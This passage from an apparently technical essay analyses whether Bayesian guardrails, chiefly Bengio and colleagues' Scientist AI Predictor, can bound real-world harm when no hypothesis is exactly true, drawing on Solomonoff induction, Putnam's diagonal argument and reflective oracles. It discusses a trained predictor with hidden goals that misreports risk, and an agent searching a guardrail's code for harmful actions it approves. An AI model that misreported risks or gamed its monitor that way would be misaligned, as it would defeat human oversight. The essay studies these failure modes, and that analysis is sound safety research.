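where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The sum runs over the programs that make the output begin with $x$, leaving out any program that merely adds bits to a shorter one on the list. The learner predicts a 1 with probability $M(x1)/M(x)$. Because some programs stop printing, the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up to less than one, and a rescaled version $\xi$ corrects this. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that $M$ is also a Bayesian mixture. Its hypotheses include every computable probability distribution, and each has positive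 prior weight.

Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, restates an error bound that Solomonoff published in 1978. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Write $\xi_t$ and $\mu_t$ for the probabilities that the learner and the truth give to a 1 at step $t$. Apart from a constant that depends on the programming language,

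$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error is at most about 347 over all time.

The proof starts from the usual limit on a Bayesian learner's excess log loss. If the prior gives the true distribution $\mu$ a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, this limit is about $K(\mu)\ln 2$, or 693 nats when $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits. On average, the excess loss equals the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the true and predicted probabilities at each step. Each divergence is at least twice the squared error, so the expected total squared error is at most half the limit.

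The learner's predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities, but the bound does not determine when. Suppose each bit records whether the robot arm dropped a crate. The bound allows an average of about 1,386 predictions that are wrong by 50 percentage points, and they could come at any time. A mistake about a rare event can last much longer. In the earlier example, the learner predicts that the arm swings out of its cage a hundredth as often as it really does, and each lift uses up only 0.0036 nats of the 693 allowed. The bound would permit this mistake for about 190,000 lifts, in which the arm would swing out about 190 times.

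If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues would require a plausibility threshold $\alpha$ below about $9 \times 10^{-304}$. As long as the plausible set contains the true hypothesis, it also contains every program of up to 1,000 bits that fits the data equally well. Many of these programs could predict that untried actions lead to disaster, so the guardrail would approve almost no new actions.

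Using the class of all programs also requires a realizability assumption, in this case that the world is computable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends Solomonoff's approach, states that the Bayesian framework has to assume the class contains the correct hypothesis. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

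### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the programming language, so its prior weight does too. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a sequence that starts with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then only ones. But one could design a language in which the second program is shorter, and a learner using that language may predict a one next. If a zero stands for a safe lift and a one for a dropped crate, the two learners may make different predictions about whether the next lift is dangerous after seeing the same ten safe lifts.

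Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that changing the language lengthens the shortest program by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that runs programs from the old language in the new one. With an interpreter of 500 bits, the limit on total squared error rises by at most 173. But the truth's prior weight can shrink by a factor of $2^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$, and $\alpha$ has to shrink with it. Sterkenburg adds that the constant depends on which two languages are compared. For any given sequence, one can choose two languages whose probabilities for it differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

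Another reply is that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. If the true distribution is computable, the predictions of learners using different languages almost surely converge to it. But this applies only to predictions of what actually happens next, so two learners can agree about every lift the arm makes and still disagree forever about a lift it is never allowed to attempt.

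### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can run Solomonoff's mixture exactly, and a diagonal argument shows that no computable learner can replace it. Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version.

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence in which the predictor never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half. Each bit of the sequence is the value to which the predictor gives the lower probability, given the earlier bits, or 0 if the two values are tied. A program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and applying this rule. Guessing the value with the higher predicted probability is therefore wrong whenever the two probabilities differ.

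If the predictor is a Bayesian mixture, the hypothesis that generates this sequence must have zero prior weight. The true probability of each bit is 1, but the predictor gives it at most 1/2, so the squared error is at least 0.25 at every step. If the true hypothesis had a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the total squared error could not exceed about 347, yet it passes that limit by step 1,387. A smaller positive weight only delays the contradiction, so a computable learner always leaves out some computable world.

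A similar world defeats any computable guardrail. Suppose the world follows a fixed program in which an action causes harm exactly when the guardrail approves it. The hypothesis describing this world predicts every observation with certainty, so if it is true, Bayes' rule never lowers its weight. If it starts with a weight of at least $\alpha$, it stays in the plausible set, and the bound for any action the guardrail is about to approve is 100 percent. A guardrail that ever approves an action in this world must therefore have left out the true hypothesis or given it an initial weight below $\alpha$. The example is artificial, but an agent with a copy of the guardrail's code could create a similar situation by searching for harmful actions that the guardrail approves.

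Putnam's argument does not apply to Solomonoff's mixture because the mixture is not computable. A program can approximate $M(x)$ from below, with estimates that only rise toward the right value. Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's predictions, which are ratios of such values, cannot be approximated this way. If they could, a program could print 1s until the approximation put the chance of another 1 above one half, print a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, so the mixture should come to predict it correctly, but each 0 appears when the mixture gives a 1 a probability above one half.

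The predictions are only limit-computable, which means a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. Allowing all limit-computable predictors into the class does not help, because Putnam's argument then applies again one level higher. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method and that every usable learner must make restrictive assumptions.

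In practice, people limit the length and running time of the programs. Neth argues that this creates a dilemma. Defenders of Solomonoff's learner answered objections to the choice of language by saying that all versions of the learner converge, but computable approximations do not always converge. Defenders can either keep convergence and give up on any usable method, or accept a usable method whose predictions may always depend on the language. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's for some choice of language and limits. A designer who is told that a guardrail's hypothesis class approximates the universal one therefore learns little about that class.

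### Worlds that contain other learners

Putnam's sequence needs a world that runs the learner's own program and reacts to it. Such worlds can arise without anyone designing them when learners meet, because each has to predict others whose behaviour depends on their predictions of it. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that learners in an infinitely repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive prior weight to the strategies the others actually use. No player could then gain much by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of learners who use that class.

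*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The hypothesis class contains, for every $t$, the strategy that cooperates until round $t$ or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. It also contains the strategy that cooperates until the opponent defects, with no deadline. A Bayesian learner with this class cooperates until it considers an imminent defection likely enough, and then defects forever. That behaviour is also in the class, so two such learners can predict each other.

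The class can be enlarged with tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Every strategy in the original class defects forever once it has defected, but returning to cooperation can be better against an opponent who may be playing tit-for-tat. The best response is then outside the larger class, so two learners who use that class are both misspecified. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

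### Reflective oracles

Their solution gives every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A question consists of a program $T$, an input and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must satisfy two conditions:

$$\Pr(T \text{ outputs } 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{answer } 1, \qquad \Pr(T \text{ outputs } 0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{answer } 0.$$

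If neither condition applies, because the probability is exactly $p$ or because $T$ may never finish, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom blocks the diagonal argument. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle about whether $T$ will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. When $q$ is below one half, $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the first condition requires $q = 1$, a contradiction. When $q$ is above one half, the second condition requires $q = 0$, also a contradiction. The only remaining value is $q = 1/2$, at which $T$ outputs 0 and 1 equally often and both conditions hold.

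Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that a program with this oracle can compute. They prove that the class contains the Bayesian mixture over its own members and the best response to that mixture. Bayesian agents can therefore give positive weight to worlds that contain other equally powerful Bayesian agents.

No computer has a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable one exists. Their algorithm builds increasingly long tables of provisional answers and backtracks whenever it finds a table is inconsistent. The answers eventually settle, but no one can tell when they have. A guardrail that relied on these answers could therefore report a low risk and later revise it, with no known margin of error in the meantime.

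Having the truth in the class also does not ensure good decisions. In one of their examples, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. Agent 1 wins if the two coins match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. Agent 1 repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 2 wins a third of the rounds but could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. It never tries this because its prior assigns a very high probability to never receiving reward again if it breaks its habit. Both agents give the true environment positive weight and learn to predict what follows from their own habits, but neither learns what would happen if it acted differently.

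Leike and colleagues recover convergence with Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its posterior and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This sampling makes the agent try actions that look bad under its prior. It is a poor remedy for a safety problem because some of those actions may cause irreversible harm.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because its convergence result relied on Thompson sampling. They prove that ordinary Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium in a known, infinitely repeated game, but their result for unknown games still uses Thompson sampling. They assume that the game is computable, every player's strategy belongs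 to the class, and the players share an oracle that settles their predictions of one another consistently. They note that the vast majority of strategies are not computable in any reasonable sense.

Wyeth and colleagues also distinguish two versions of the grain of truth. The weaker version requires only that a player's mixture give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the real environment. The stronger version requires positive prior weight on the real environment. Bengio and colleagues' harm bound needs the stronger version and a known lower limit on that weight.

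*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by including the agent in its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, and the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its behaviour is then evidence about how similar agents will behave. If two identical agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each can infer that the other will probably make the same choice, and cooperate for that reason. Predictions converge to the truth if the real universe is in the class. To meet this condition, the framework uses reflective oracles to build a class that includes all computable universes and gives simpler ones more prior weight.

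None of these results gives a useful limit on harm. They show that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, but a program describing a universe with several learners would be long, so its weight would be tiny. Convergence to equilibrium does not prevent harm either, since two players who defect forever in the prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium.

### The catch-all

A more modest approach from philosophers of science is to list the hypotheses one can think of and reserve some probability for "none of these". Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, call this last option the catch-all and define it as the set of all probability distributions over the evidence that no listed hypothesis covers. They connect it with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's "unconceived alternatives", theories that nobody has yet thought of.

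Their example is a food inspector who tests dishes for *Salmonella*. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless. Bayes' rule with equal priors therefore makes her almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But the result is so unlikely under both hypotheses that she thinks of a third, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

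A catch-all would leave room for the third hypothesis, but Bayes' rule cannot update the catch-all itself because its likelihood is undefined. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates the problem with a coin. Saying that heads has a probability of 0.7 fixes the probability of any series of tosses, while saying that the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.75 does not, because the range covers many distributions that give the same tosses different probabilities. One could average over that range by choosing weights within it, but nobody can choose sensible weights for the catch-all because nobody can list its members.

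Suppose the inspector gives the catch-all a prior weight of 1 percent and divides the rest equally between her two hypotheses. If five positive tests had probability zero under the catch-all, its posterior weight would be zero. If they had probability one, it would be 98 percent. The data do not determine where the weight should fall between these two figures.

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed giving the catch-all no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop two versions of this idea. In the "vocal" version, symbols for the catch-all's prior and likelihood remain in every formula as unknowns. In the "silent" version, the learner states only probabilities conditional on the current list of hypotheses. A guardrail using the vocal version would give a harm estimate containing unknown terms, while one using the silent version would give the same number as a guardrail with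 no catch-all.

### Adding hypotheses later

The catch-all is more useful as a source of weight for hypotheses thought of later. When the inspector suspects that her strips are faulty, she moves some weight from the catch-all to that new hypothesis. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" and objected that later theories would have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities. In the silent version, the inspector chooses a posterior weight for the new hypothesis and scales the others down, keeping the ratios between them.

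Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that all the versions Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed lose the usual guarantee of convergence, even after the true hypothesis has joined the list. Convergence can fail if people endlessly propose false hypotheses tailored to past data. Suppose a learner is nearly certain, correctly, that a coin is fair. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin had to land exactly as it did and will land heads from now on. This hypothesis gives the past tosses a probability of one, while the true one gives them a probability of about one in a million. Even with a prior weight of 0.001, the false hypothesis would have odds of about 1,000 to 1 over the true one. The first tail refutes it, but by then someone may have proposed another hypothesis that fits all the tosses so far.

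This resembles Grünwald and Langford's lucky classifiers, except that the new hypotheses fit the past by design. Sterkenburg and de Heide address this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for old data. They set its likelihood on past observations equal to the probability the learner had given them, and they limit the prior weight available to new hypotheses. The learner then converges to the truth once someone has formulated it.

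Ignoring old data can delay a warning. If the inspector's suspicion about the strips starts at 1 percent, the five positive tests no longer count in its favour. She expects the next dish to test positive with a probability of about 20 percent, so each further positive test multiplies the odds of contamination by five. Three more positive tests bring the probability of contamination above one half. Similarly, if a hypothesis about a new danger were added to a guardrail after a series of accidents, the guardrail would need more accidents before it gave a warning, unless the hypothesis started with a weight above $\alpha$.

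The proof of Proposition 4.2 extends to a growing list if new hypotheses receive limited weight. Suppose the $k$th addition enters with weight $p_k$, and the learner multiplies all the earlier weights by $1-p_k$. If the truth enters with weight $w$, the chance that its weight ever falls below

$$\delta\, w \prod_{k} (1-p_k)$$

is at most $\delta$, where the product runs over all later additions. If every $p_k$ is 10 percent, a hundred additions reduce the product to about 0.00003, and it goes on shrinking toward zero. If $p_k = 1/(k+1)^2$, the product never falls below one half. Earman's objection then applies, because the thousandth addition starts with a weight of about one in a million. To protect it with $\delta = 0.01$, the threshold $\alpha$ would have to be below about $10^{-8}$. And this protection begins only when someone thinks of the right hypothesis, so accidents before then are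 outside the guarantee.

### A catch-all in the guardrail

A designer could put the catch-all in the plausible set to protect against dangers that nobody has thought of. The catch-all makes no prediction about harm, so the designer has to assign it one. The cautious choice is certain harm, but the guardrail uses the highest estimate in the set, so its bound becomes 100 percent for every action and it rejects them all. Safe operation can't remove the catch-all, because the catch-all has no likelihood. Reducing its weight makes no difference until the weight falls below $\alpha$, and then the catch-all has no effect. Assigning it a lower risk, such as 15 percent, would let a guardrail with a 20 percent limit approve some actions, but the designer would have no basis for that figure.

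Averaging avoids this all-or-nothing behaviour. If the catch-all keeps a fixed weight of 1 percent and counts as certain harm, it adds at most one percentage point to the average estimate for any action. The effect is like that of a slightly stricter limit. The catch-all adds most to the actions with the lowest estimated harm under the listed hypotheses, and it adds the same amount to a routine lift as to an untried one if their estimates under those hypotheses are equal.

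A designer could also give the catch-all a likelihood by inventing predictions for it, such as an even chance of dropping each crate, but this makes it an ordinary hypothesis. If the arm drops half its crates and the list contains only rates of 10 and 30 percent, the invented hypothesis's weight relative to the 30 percent hypothesis grows by a factor of 1,000 after about 79 crates on average, and the guardrail rightly stops the arm. If the arm drops one crate in ten, the invented hypothesis's weight falls from 1 percent to below 0.1 percent after about six crates, and the guardrail then approves lifts again, including the first lift of a cracked crate.

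## The 2026 Scientist AI argument, whose guarantee is relative to the posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, also starts from a class of all programs. It presents a safety argument for Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio co-leads. The core of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that learns to answer questions in ordinary language with probabilities close to a Bayesian posterior. Separate code takes any actions, and before releasing an answer it uses the Predictor to estimate how much harm the release is likely to cause.

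In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a recipe will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that giving the user this figure will lead to harm, so the system returns no answer.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Unlike the 2025 harm bound, it holds even if every hypothesis in the class is false, because it defines "dangerous" using the posterior's harm estimates.

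### Requirement 3.11

The hypotheses are causal models. Each is a program that supplies, for every true-or-false statement about the world, an equation that fixes its truth from other statements and some random coin flips. Write $P^*$ for the true process, $P_0$ for the prior and $P_n$ for the posterior after $n$ records. The prior must give every causal model $W$ a positive weight. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it yields the true process,

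$$P_0(\,\cdot \mid W) = P^*(\,\cdot\,),$$

and Requirement 3.11 is that at least one correct model exists. Together, the two conditions amount to the realizability assumption of the 2025 paper.

Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement in a short remark. Their models can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length, with a prior that favours shorter descriptions. They then invoke the Church-Turing thesis, that a computer program can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules, to argue that every known scientific model should be expressible.

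This argument does not fully justify Requirement 3.11. A program can express Newton's mechanics, but Newton's mechanics is not the true process. The requirement holds only if some program reproduces the true process exactly, which means the world must be computable. The Church-Turing thesis does not establish that, because it is about calculation rather than nature.

The formal definition is also narrower than "any program". Each statement may depend directly on only finitely many other statements and fair coin flips. If an event depends on $m$ flips in total, its probability must be a whole-number multiple of $2^{-m}$, so no such model can give the robot arm exactly a 10 percent chance of dropping a crate. With 20 flips, the nearest value is off by about four in ten million. By the earlier inequality for stand-ins, this error adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the harm bound's failure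 probability over 10,000 crates. The approximation is good enough for most purposes, but one of the simplest processes in this subject does not meet the requirement as written.

The requirement also doesn't settle how much weight the correct model gets. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the speaker assumes that somebody supplies "a fairly uninformed flat prior". No prior can be flat over infinitely many mutually exclusive models. The paper instead suggests a prior based on description length, which again gives the correct model a tiny weight if its description is long.

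### Informative data

A further requirement concerns the records from which the Predictor learns. Let $D_n$ be the first $n$ records and $\mathcal{O}$ everything that is observable in principle. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one thing is expected to reveal about another. Requirement 3.16 is that

$$I_{P_0}(D_n; W) \to I_{P_0}(\mathcal{O}; W),$$

so the data eventually reveal as much about the causal models as observing everything observable would.

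A dataset can count as fully informative and still contain no information about a particular danger. A statement counts as directly observable only if there is a positive chance that somebody will eventually record it. If nobody ever runs the arm at double speed, its behaviour at that speed is outside $\mathcal{O}$ unless it follows from what people do observe. Two causal models can then make different predictions about that speed, and the data will never show which is right.

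Bengio and colleagues also require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, which formalizes the idea that the laws of nature do not change. This helps when the past lifts triggered the relevant part of the mechanism. But an unchanging mechanism can include a rule that the joint slips above a certain speed, and slow lifts never trigger that rule.

### Which results need a correct model

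Most of the accuracy argument concerns how closely the Predictor matches $P_n$. Its training loss is zero only at $P_n$, so more computation should bring it closer, whether or not $P_n$ is right about the world. Proposition 4.14 limits overconfidence relative to the posterior. For example, as training continues, it becomes rare for the Predictor to give a probability above 95 percent when the posterior is below 90 percent. This result doesn't require a correct model either. Bengio and colleagues define an "accurate" Predictor as one that approaches $P_n$, interprets statements as intended and avoids such overconfidence. A Predictor can meet that definition and still be badly wrong about the arm.

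Data enter with Proposition 4.16, on statements whose truth follows from the observations. With enough data and computation, the Predictor comes to classify them as the posterior would after unlimited data. The proof relies on the posterior converging, with probability one under the true process, and cites the informative-data requirement for this. It does not cite Requirement 3.11, but this step needs something like it. Doob's theorem covers data drawn from the prior's own mixture, $P_0$. If a correct model has prior weight $w$, then for every event $E$

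$$P_0(E) \ge w\,P^*(E).$$

Anything that has probability zero under $P_0$ therefore has probability zero under $P^*$, so the convergence also holds under $P^*$. Without a correct model, convergence can fail, as it did for the fair coin with hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75.

The same inequality shows how a small $w$ weakens the bound. If the information still missing from the data averages $s$ bits over worlds drawn from the prior, it averages at most $s/w$ bits in the true world. This bound also goes to zero in the limit, but with $w = 2^{-1000}$ it gives no useful assurance for any dataset that people could collect.

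### Theorem 5.26

The safety theorem addresses a different worry, that training might produce a network with hidden goals, which reports low risks in order to bring something about. Let $H$ be a harm that the designers specify. For a Predictor $Q$, the theorem compares the posterior probability of $H$ when the system releases $Q$'s answers through the guardrail with its posterior probability when the system never answers. With $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the added risk is

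$$a_H(Q) = \max\big\{0,\; \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{guarded } Q) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{no answers})\big\}.$$

$Q$ is dangerous if $a_H(Q)$ exceeds a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$ that the designers choose.

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands of similar training loss. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

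$$\Pr(Q \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The bound holds because the dangerous share in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over bands is too. For example, if at most one starting Predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million.

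Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly. They argue that both are small because serious harm takes many false all-clears that fit together, and because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given misjudgement, and the misjudgements were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. They offer this figure as an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence.

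The calculation counts only misjudgements that depart from $P_n$. If $P_n$ itself rates a certain kind of harmful reply as safe, a Predictor that copies $P_n$ faithfully makes all 10,000 misjudgements because of that one error, with zero training loss. Misspecification can therefore cause the coordinated misjudgements that the argument treats as astronomically rare.

### Guardrail adequacy

For the exact posterior to count as safe, the argument needs another assumption, which the paper calls guardrail adequacy:

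$$a_H(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}.$$

A system that used $P_n$ itself behind the guardrail must not add more than the permitted risk. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this, because small risks can build up. Suppose the guardrail allows each answer to add just under 0.1 to the log odds of harm, and the additions accumulate. After 100 answers that each add 0.099, a harm with a starting probability of one in a million has a probability of about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

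An appendix gives a simpler result that assumes guardrail adequacy but doesn't need $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$. As the Predictor approaches $P_n$, the deployed system's added risk approaches the added risk of $P_n$, and that risk is within the limit. Both sides of this comparison are again posterior probabilities. Whether $P_n$ detects the relevant hazards is, according to Bengio and colleagues, "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

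### An honest Predictor that misses a 20 percent risk

Suppose a warehouse operator asks the Predictor whether running the robot arm at double speed would clear a backlog. The operator will try double speed if the system answers and keep the arm at its usual speed if the system stays silent. The true chance of an injury that day is 0.05 percent at the usual speed and 20 percent at double speed. But nobody has tried double speed, and $P_n$, which the Predictor matches exactly, puts the chance of an injury at that speed at 0.1 percent.

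Let the designers set $A_{\text{safe}}$ to 1, which allows the odds of injury to rise by a factor of about 2.7, and let the guardrail use the same limit for this single answer. Then

$$\operatorname{logit}(0.001) - \operatorname{logit}(0.0005) \approx 0.69,$$

so the guardrail releases the answer and guardrail adequacy holds. The Predictor does not count as dangerous. If training always produced this Predictor, the probability that the theorem bounds would be zero. Under the true process the added risk is

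$$\operatorname{logit}(0.2) - \operatorname{logit}(0.0005) \approx 6.2,$$

which means that the odds of injury rise about 500-fold.

This can happen even if Requirement 3.11 holds. If a correct causal model has a posterior weight of 0.25 percent and all the other models predict no extra danger from the higher speed, the average is 0.1 percent. The 2025 paper's guardrail would handle this case better because it uses the highest estimate among the plausible hypotheses. With a plausibility threshold of 0.001, the correct model stays in the plausible set and the bound is 20 percent. If no model in the class predicts the danger, both guardrails allow the higher speed.

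### From the posterior to real harm

Requirement 3.11 does offer a way to turn a posterior probability into a limit on real harm, although the paper does not take it. Let $W^*$ be a correct model. The posterior is an average in which $W^*$ has weight $P_n(W^*)$, so for any event $E$

$$P^*(E \mid D_n) \le \frac{P_n(E)}{P_n(W^*)}.$$

In the example, dividing 0.1 percent by 0.25 percent gives a limit of 40 percent, safely above the true 20. (The guardrail asks about the effects of an intervention, which the paper's formal language does not yet include, so this step also assumes that $W^*$ is right about interventions.)

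The operator does not know $P_n(W^*)$. Proposition 4.2 of the 2025 paper applies here, but it only keeps this weight above a fraction $\delta$ of its prior value. For a 1,000-bit model and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit on the probability of real harm falls below 100 percent only if the posterior probability of harm is below about $9 \times 10^{-304}$, the same figure the plausibility threshold had to meet. The Predictor reports its answers to a fixed number of binary digits, and with 32 digits the smallest positive value it can report is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. A guarantee about real harm therefore needs the same assumption as before, including a usable lower limit on the prior weight.

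### How much the theorem leaves open

In its favour, the 2026 theorem addresses a problem that the 2025 bound leaves aside by assuming an exact posterior. Any real system would have to use a trained approximation, and a network with hidden goals could misreport the risk of exactly those actions that serve the goals, even if the hypothesis class were perfect. The two papers can be seen as covering different steps, with the 2026 theorem relating the network to the posterior and the 2025 bound relating the posterior to the world. It makes sense to study the first step separately because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it depends on optimization, so more computation can improve it without more data.

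But then the second link is still as weak as before, and the paper's list of exclusions makes this easy to overlook. The paper sets aside "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by a lack of data or computation. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise excludes "one-off honest mistakes". If the posterior misses a hazard, the error is honest, but it is neither uncoordinated nor one-off, because the system repeats it whenever the situation comes up, and so does every other Predictor trained toward the same posterior.

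How much this matters depends on how the system is used. People asking ordinary questions may seldom run into the posterior's blind spots, but the announcement also recommends the system for monitoring other AI systems and blocking their harmful actions. Suppose the posterior badly underrates the danger of one action in 10,000. An agent that considers 10,000 unrelated actions has a 63 percent chance of encountering at least one of these, and will propose it if it looks the most profitable. The paper leaves adversarial queries and the safety of agents built around the Predictor to later work. The second reading therefore seems more important for a guardrail on a capable agent, because the argument may make deception by the guardrail unlikely but does not bound the harm it lets through.

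Public discussion of the argument up to early October 2026 seems to come mostly from LawZero and its collaborators, and it concentrates on hidden goals. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat the Predictor as one safeguard among several, alongside access controls, independent verification, monitoring and human approval. If an agent proposes a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chance that the patch interrupts an essential service, and other checks would add their own evidence before the patch goes ahead. Lu and Bengio do not discuss realizability, but such layers could catch a hazard missing from the posterior, provided that at least one of them works without relying on the posterior, as a speed limiter on the robot arm would.

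## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

People who cannot model the whole world often know reliable facts about parts of it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues left open whether a harm bound could be based on such partial explanations. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, formalizes them. In its simplest version, a hypothesis is a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and it assigns no weights to the distributions in the set. This lets it specify some features of the world without specifying the rest.

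*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) motivates the change with a coin example in which an ordinary Bayesian learner fails. The learner assumes the coin has a fixed, unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior. The coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of a long run of tails, the learner puts the chance of heads at about one third, just before an even longer run of heads. If heads counts as harm, the learner estimates the risk at about 33 percent when it is really 100 percent, and more data does not fix the error.

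Gelb, like Demski and Garrabrant, argues that an agent cannot hold an exact model of the world it acts in. A commenter objects that learning does not always require simulation, because a learner can distinguish two very hard-to-compute functions by asking for their values on one easy input. Someone replies that this is true but such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that a learnable class would contain an exact description of the universe.

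### A rule for every second bit

Suppose the warehouse log has two bits per crate. The odd-numbered bit is 1 if the crate arrives cracked, and the even-numbered bit is 1 if the robot arm drops it. The arm drops every cracked crate and no others, so each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. The odd-numbered bits depend on suppliers, roads and weather, and nobody has a model of them.

An ordinary hypothesis has to predict every bit, so it must combine the rule with a guess about the cracks. Suppose the hypothesis "Copy" contains the rule and gives each crate an even chance of being cracked, while its rival, "Separate", gives every bit a 1 percent chance of being 1, independently of the others. If they start with equal weights and the first 17 crates arrive intact, the odds against Copy reach about 93,000 to 1, because it predicts the odd-numbered bits badly. A cracked crate then arrives.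 This is 50 times as probable under Copy as under Separate, but the odds against Copy are still about 1,900 to 1. With a plausibility threshold $\alpha$ of 0.001, Copy is outside the plausible set, so the guardrail puts the risk of a drop at 1 percent, although the arm is certain to drop the crate. The accident restores Copy to the set, but if 12 more intact crates arrive and then a cracked one, the guardrail will again put the risk at 1 percent.

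The operator could add a hypothesis that combines the rule with a 1 percent rate of cracks, which would work until the suppliers changed. No list of such guesses covers every case. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that if each odd-numbered bit takes the value the learner considers less likely, the true process has zero prior weight.

One credal set contains the truth in all these cases:

$$C = \{\mu : \mu(Z_{2k} = Z_{2k-1}) = 1 \text{ for every } k\}.$$

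The odd-numbered bits may be random, uncomputable or chosen by an adversary. An average over the set, such as Copy, is a single distribution that again makes definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. Kosoy uses a similar example in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) to explain that averaging would therefore bring the problem back.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) proves that a learner can use any countable collection of these sets that meets a technical condition on how they change as data arrive. There is a forecasting method whose predictions converge to every set in the collection that contains the true process. Kosoy calls this setting "partially realizable". In the example, the forecast probability that the next even-numbered bit repeats its predecessor tends to one. The proof uses an imagined prediction market in which gamblers bet on each set. The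 forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers as a group cannot profit, so no gambler can exploit a persistent error for unlimited gain.

A predictor can also learn the rule without credal sets. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) recounts Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's finding that a rescaled version of Solomonoff's mixture over all programs learns every computable rule of this kind. The original mixture can fail on this pattern, infinitely often giving the correct even-numbered bit a probability well below one.

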